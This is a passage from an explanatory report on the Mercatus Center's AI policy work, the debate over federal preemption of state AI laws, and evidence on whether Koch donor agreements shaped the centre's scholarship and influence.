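### A draft bill to override state laws

Ball also helped write a bill, apparently while SB 1047 was still pending, with Van Lindberg, a lawyer, and Brian Chau, who writes From the New World. Chau announced the bill there, saying that stopping SB 1047 was not enough and that Congress should make such state laws illegal. The draft would preempt state laws that the three men regarded as de facto bans on open research and publishing. States could still regulate fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in fields such as medicine. Chau said the draft was limited in this way because established industries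 preferred the existing rules and would fight any attempt to override them.

The proposal also included a rebuttable presumption that a user who harmed somebody by misusing a model was responsible. The developer would share or take over the responsibility only if the user showed that a failure of the model had caused the harm. This would protect developers, since few users could prove much about the inner workings of a model. It would do little to help a victim if the user had no money or could not be found.

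Mercatus probably did not produce the draft. Chau's announcement does not mention the centre, and the Mercatus page that lists Ball's briefs, newsletter posts and even radio interviews does not include it. Ball was also affiliated at the time with the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. *Dean Ball*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists, describes him as a nonresident senior fellow there and a research fellow at Mercatus.

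### Departures to the White House and other institutes

In April 2025 Ball left for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Later that year he moved to the Foundation for American Innovation. Mittelsteadt had already gone to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Thierer had been at R Street for several years.

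Some work by former Mercatus scholars belongs to other organisations. Mittelsteadt's March 2025 comment on the planned AI Action Plan was a Cato Institute filing. It warned that government efforts to combat ideological bias in AI could stifle experimentation, and that new tariffs conflicted with the aim of American leadership in AI. Thierer's September 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, the *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), lists R Street as his employer. He was still there in July 2026, when *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026) responded to a Federal Trade Commission proposal.

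### Preemption and state laws in 2025 and 2026

Congress took up preemption in 2025, when Republicans tried to add a temporary pause on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In December, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The following June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a nationwide framework (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

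The clearest Mercatus contribution to this debate is an article Marar published in March 2026 on Truth on the Market, a blog about competition law and economics. He supported the Trump administration's plan to override state AI rules but thought it left out too much. He asked Congress for a federal privacy law that would replace those of more than 20 states, partly so that companies could more easily obtain depersonalised data for training models. He also wanted a tax deduction for the full cost to businesses of training workers to use AI, faster permits for data centres, and antitrust cases based on evidence of actual harm to competition. The article was commentary, not a submission to Congress or an agency.

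No Mercatus testimony on a specific AI bill has come to light, nor has any formal comment or brief from the centre on the proposed pause, the executive order, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or Colorado's AI Act. This is weak evidence that none exists, because state legislatures keep written testimony in their own separate records. Palagashvili's Senate testimony in July 2026 was about AI and employment in general. SB 53, which Wiener wrote after the veto of his first bill, covers transparency and whistleblowers, two of the subjects Ball had suggested, but Ball had left Mercatus before the bill became law.

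Mercatus has claimed less for its AI work than for its work on labour. In its January 2026 newsletter, it credited Palagashvili's research with bringing portable job benefits from the margins of debate into bipartisan legislation. In the section on AI, it named no bill and claimed no comparable success.

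## Whether donors shape the work, and how much influence it has

Critics of the Mercatus Center argue that the Koch network pays for research its political groups can use, and that a public university's name makes this research look disinterested. Some of the best evidence comes from Koch officials. In 2014 Brian Hooks, a longtime senior Mercatus official, told a meeting of Koch donors that its scholars produced research "that groups in this network can rely on". The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, published a recording and also found that American Encore, a Koch-supported political group, had mentioned Mercatus nearly a dozen times in one policy paper.

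Clayton Coppin, a historian who taught at George Mason, called Mercatus "a lobbying group disguised as a disinterested academic program" in a confidential study for Bill Koch, who had fought his brother Charles in court for years. SourceWatch's *Mercatus Center* quotes the passage.

Carrie Conko, then a Mercatus vice president, replied to such charges that the centre's scholarship was independent and peer-reviewed, and that its conflict-of-interest rules were stricter than those of most academic centres. She and Hooks could both be right, since honest research can still be useful to a political network. His remark shows what donors hoped to get for their money, but not whether they influenced the results.

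### The donor agreements released in 2018

The most damaging documents came out in April 2018, when George Mason University released gift agreements to Samantha Parsons, a former student who worked for the activist group UnKoch My Campus. The donors paid into funds for the salaries of professors affiliated with Mercatus. A five-member committee chose each professor, and the donor could name two of its members, according to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*. Donors had similar rights on advisory boards, which could recommend firing a professor who fell short of agreed standards. Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Koch Money* traces the clause on committee members to agreements from 2007 and 2009 and describes such terms as unusual.

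Ángel Cabrera, the university's president, told staff that the agreements "fall short of the standards of academic independence I expect". He had written in 2014 that academic freedom was "never for sale", and in 2016 denied that Koch gifts restricted it. FIRE, a free-speech group that takes money from the Charles Koch Foundation, concluded in *Open records request reveals donor influence at George Mason University* that the arrangements threatened academic freedom.

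The Charles Koch Foundation responded in *An open letter to our current and future university partners* (2018). It called the agreements old and inactive, and said they had let it recommend candidates but not require the university to hire anyone. It said normal hiring procedures were followed, and the faculty approved some candidates and rejected others. A week later, the foundation's director of university relations said in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants* (2018) that it was inaccurate to report that donors had a say in "the hiring or firing" of professors.

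The records support much of this reply. Cabrera's emails, which appear in UnKoch My Campus' *Donor Influence at George Mason Finally Exposed*, confirm that all but one of the agreements had expired and that all but the earliest gave the university the final decision. The unexpired agreement dated from April 2011, and its donor agreed to cancel it. It was probably not a Koch agreement, since the only 2011 Mercatus agreement in UnKoch My Campus' *Koch Foundation Contracts and Proposals* is for a professorship named after the bank BB&T.

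But Hardin's denial was too broad. A donor with two of the five seats needs only one more vote to decide whom the committee recommends, and the foundation conceded in its own letter that it had "a say in recommending candidates". That is less than the power to hire, but more influence than donors normally have.

UnKoch My Campus lists ten Mercatus donor agreements between 1990 and 2011, all for endowed professorships. None covered the research fellows who write on AI policy, whom Mercatus employs itself, so the agreements provide no direct evidence about its AI work. But they show that donors to the centre once sought a role in choosing scholars, which makes it reasonable to ask about the terms of later gifts.

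Those terms are now somewhat easier to find. Bethany Letiecq, a professor who led the campaign for disclosure, writes in the American Association of University Professors' *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency* that a university review of 314 agreements supporting faculty posts found potential problems in 29. The Conversation's *Why some public universities get to keep their donors secret* reports that in May 2019 the university began requiring donors to put conditions in writing, which makes them public records, and the Koch foundation promised to publish its multi-year agreements with universities. A gift made directly to Mercatus could fall outside both reforms, because the centre is a separate corporation.

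### The dispute over public records

That separateness was disputed again in 2018. Virginia's Freedom of Information Act gives citizens access to the records of public bodies, including George Mason. The Intercept, an investigative news site, asked the university for messages between Mercatus staff and journalists. The university refused because the staff worked for "an independent 501(c)3 not-for-profit organization".

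The Intercept's *Koch-Funded Think Tank Linked to George Mason University* (2018) contrasted this answer with Mercatus's affiliation agreement with the university, which calls Mercatus "a Center of the University". The agreement let Mercatus use the university's name and seal, and required it to mention the university in everything it published. The provost approved all members of the Mercatus board. Mercatus leased campus offices for $1 over 28 years, and its staff had university email addresses. According to The Intercept, messages to those addresses went to a private server that Mercatus had registered, so the university could not read them.

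Under the Virginia law, an organisation is a public body if it depends mainly on public funds or if a public body created it to carry out delegated functions or give advice. Mercatus takes no government money, so the critics' legal case rests on delegated functions. The Virginia Supreme Court ruled on a similar claim in December 2019, after a student group sought Koch gift agreements from the George Mason University Foundation. Justice Cleo Powell (2019) wrote for the court in *Transparent GMU, et al. v. George Mason University, et al* that the foundation's records were not open to such requests.

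The ruling did not decide Mercatus's legal status, but it weakens the case against the centre. The foundation's president was also a vice president of the university, and if an organisation that close to the university is legally private, Mercatus probably is too. Critics can still fairly complain that the centre gains academic standing from a public university without accepting the same public scrutiny.

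The dispute also limits what anyone can learn about AI donors. According to Letiecq, the 2018 agreements became public only because copies had turned up in a university filing cabinet. An agreement between a donor and Mercatus about AI research would normally be unavailable to the public, so the fact that none has surfaced is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Changing scholars' views or choosing scholars who agree

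Donors might lead scholars to write what they otherwise wouldn't, or donors and the centre might choose people who already agree with them. Either process would produce briefs against AI licensing, so the briefs alone can't show which is happening. The difference would appear when a scholar changed his mind or a study produced an unwelcome result.

The 2018 agreements gave donors a role in choosing professors through seats on a selection committee. Donors also had seats on an advisory board that could recommend dismissing professors. This gave them possible leverage over professors already in the job, who had a reason to keep donors content.

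For AI, the available evidence suggests that the centre selects scholars who already share its views. Mercatus Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Scholar* (2025), a job advertisement from February of that year, listed core values that began with advancing classical liberal ideas, including free markets and limited government, and included a commitment to innovation "while addressing legitimate safety concerns". It asked applicants to highlight their past podcasts, newsletters and articles on AI, so the centre could learn their opinions before hiring them. Someone who wanted a federal licensing agency for AI would have had little reason to apply.

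The advertisement shows that Mercatus wanted to hire people who shared its principles. It does not mention donors, and a free-market centre with different donors could have published the same one. It is unknown whether donors asked Mercatus to hire this way or gave to a centre that already did.

A common defence of such funding is that donors choose scholars who already agree with them. *Money and the Unflappable Economist*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking essay critical of the Koch gifts, reports that many economists saw little harm in them because the funded professors had settled their beliefs long before. The essay replies that donors can still change what universities teach and study. Suppose that ten scholars write about AI licensing and three oppose it. If a donor pays for seven more opponents, ten of the seventeen now oppose it, although nobody has changed their mind. This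 would mislead a legislator who judged the issue by counting experts, but it would not make any of the arguments better or worse.

Don Boudreaux, a George Mason economist and Mercatus scholar, wanted critics to judge the Koch gifts by academic standards. Econlib, a free-market economics site, agreed that it is much easier to expose a donation than to prove that it led to hiring unworthy scholars. Hardin pointed out that professors hired with Koch money had won teaching awards and international recognition. This answers the charge that the gifts lowered standards, but they could still have tilted the debate, since able scholars can do that as well as poor ones.

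### Evidence against donor control

If donors dictated conclusions, Mercatus scholars would probably disagree less than they do. Marar and Ball, for example, disagreed about how far to trust courts, and Ball softened towards some of the ideas behind SB 1047 while still at the centre. But none of the scholars has argued for licensing AI models in general. Such limited disagreement is what one would expect from a centre that chooses people with similar principles and then leaves them fairly free.

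A study of health care provides a harder test. In July 2018 the Mercatus scholar Charles Blahous estimated that Medicare for All, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a single public health insurer, would add about $32.6 trillion to federal spending over ten years. His figures also implied that total national health spending, public and private, would fall by about $2 trillion. Sanders cited the saving in support of his plan.

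Mercatus kept the figure but worked hard to change how people understood it. Over three weeks, an outreach associate sent policymakers and journalists four emails promoting the paper and fact-checks that favoured the centre's reading. Mercatus also bought Facebook advertisements. Blahous argued that the saving came from assuming large cuts in payments to doctors and hospitals, and preferred a scenario with higher payments. The Intercept objected that the plan itself called for the lower rates, though it acknowledged that most fact-checkers sided with Blahous.

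A centre that let donors control its results would be unlikely to publish a number so useful to Sanders. The campaign that followed publication is more ambiguous, since it could reflect either concern for the centre's political message or an author's wish to correct readers he thought had misunderstood him. Donors may affect which findings a centre promotes more than they affect the findings themselves, although this episode does not show that they influenced either.

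### Comparison with Americans for Prosperity

Americans for Prosperity is an advocacy group in the Koch network. Richard Fink, who founded Mercatus, also co-founded the group's sister foundation with Charles Koch's brother David. In a comment on the planned federal AI Action Plan, Americans for Prosperity (2025) praised the veto of SB 1047 and asked the White House to push for a moratorium that would give policymakers time to learn about AI. It wanted rules that addressed particular uses and applied after harm occurred, and no special restrictions on open-source models. The Abundance Institute and others signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which asked Congress for a temporary framework to override state AI laws.

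| Issue | Americans for Prosperity | Mercatus scholars |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed it | Ball opposed it |
| Timing of enforcement | After harm | Usually after harm, but Mittelsteadt accepted prior approval for medical devices |
| Open-source models | Opposed restrictions | Ball wanted federal guidelines that suited them |
| State AI laws | Supported temporary preemption | Marar supported preemption, while Ball also recommended new state laws on deepfakes |
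| Reporting by developers | Its foundation opposed a federal reporting rule | Ball wanted leading laboratories to disclose more |

The last row does not show a direct conflict, because Ball was not writing about the same rule. In *AI regulation*, Americans for Prosperity's foundation objected to reporting requirements that the Commerce Department had proposed under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Someone could support transparency in general and still think this was the wrong law to use.

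The agreement in the other rows is weak evidence of donor control because selection would produce it too. Suppose the two organisations would have a 95 percent chance of agreeing on SB 1047 if donors dictated their positions, and a 90 percent chance if both simply employed people who favour free markets. Learning that they agree would multiply the odds of dictation by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

Differences between groups that share a donor are more informative, but they don't rule out influence. A donor might want an advocacy group to campaign on simple positions and a research centre to explore more complicated ones. Better evidence of influence would be a Mercatus scholar who reversed a position soon after a donor did, or a draft that changed after a donor read it. No such case is publicly known in Mercatus's work on AI.

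### Influence before AI

The strongest evidence of Mercatus's influence is more than twenty years old. In 2001 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, asked the public which federal regulations it should revise or abolish. It received 71 proposals, 44 of them from Mercatus. The White House then chose 23 rules for its list of targets, 14 of which Mercatus had proposed, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SourceWatch quotes. Elsewhere SourceWatch suggests that all 44 were on the list, which can't be right if it had only 23 rules.

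If all 23 came from the 71 proposals, the White House accepted 14 of Mercatus's 44, or 32 percent, and 9 of the other 27, or 33 percent. Mercatus therefore did no better per proposal than everyone else. It had a large effect on the list because it sent in so many proposals, which takes staff and money. Donors could plausibly gain influence this way without changing the research.

Congress also paid more attention to the centre over time. The Center for Public Integrity counted 32 mentions of Mercatus in the Congressional Record and committee reports from 1999 to 2008, and 93 in the next seven years or so. Many of the later mentions referred to scholars who were testifying. A mention doesn't show that Congress agreed with Mercatus, but two budget resolutions in 2015 cited its estimate of the jobs that would disappear under President Obama's health care law.

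A dispute about lobbying began in 2006, when the same news organisation reported that Mercatus had spent $227,000 on more than 400 trips by government officials and their aides between 2000 and 2005. The trips averaged less than $570 each. According to DeSmog, an organisation at the time had to register as a lobbying group if it spent more than $24,500 in six months trying to influence government representatives. Mercatus spent over $55,000 on congressional travel in both 2004 and 2005, and it never registered.

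Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, saw "no conceivable argument" for its failure to do so. Conko replied that Mercatus "does not engage in lobbying". Two half-year periods at the limit add up to only $49,000, so if the trips counted towards the limit, Mercatus must have exceeded it in at least one half of each year. But Mercatus could regard a seminar for congressional staff as education. The dispute therefore depends on the purpose of the trips, which can't be determined from the totals.

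### Influence and criticism in the AI debate

For AI, there is no comparable published count of trips Mercatus paid for, or list of federal rules with most entries traced to the centre. Mercatus's best-documented connection to federal AI policy is Ball's later work on the AI Action Plan.

The closest thing to a donor-based criticism of Mercatus's AI work also rests on that connection. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025) points out that Ball had been a fellow at a centre that received millions of dollars from a Koch foundation. It also notes that Americans for Prosperity praised the plan in a White House statement, alongside praise from Meta, IBM and Chevron.

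DeSmog's account suggests that Mercatus gave a future official a place to develop his ideas, which is a modest form of influence. It does not show that Koch money shaped the plan. Ball wrote for the government, not for Mercatus, and had already published his opinions in his own newsletter. Companies such as Meta and Chevron had their own reasons to like a plan that promised more data centres and energy.

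Most other criticism in the AI debate has different targets. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* is about AI companies and governments. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complains that within fifteen months OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Public Citizen opposes federal preemption because it would remove state protections against deepfakes and workplace surveillance. Both groups challenge the light regulation that Mercatus scholars support, but their arguments don't depend on who funds Mercatus. Neither do the arguments of readers who disputed Ball's views on liability.

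Mercatus has also been an accuser in a dispute about hidden influence. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit with federal grants, drew criticism for its role in promoting state AI bills. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused the forum of "hiding" its work to shape AI policy. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants* names R Street and Mercatus among the groups that focused on the forum.
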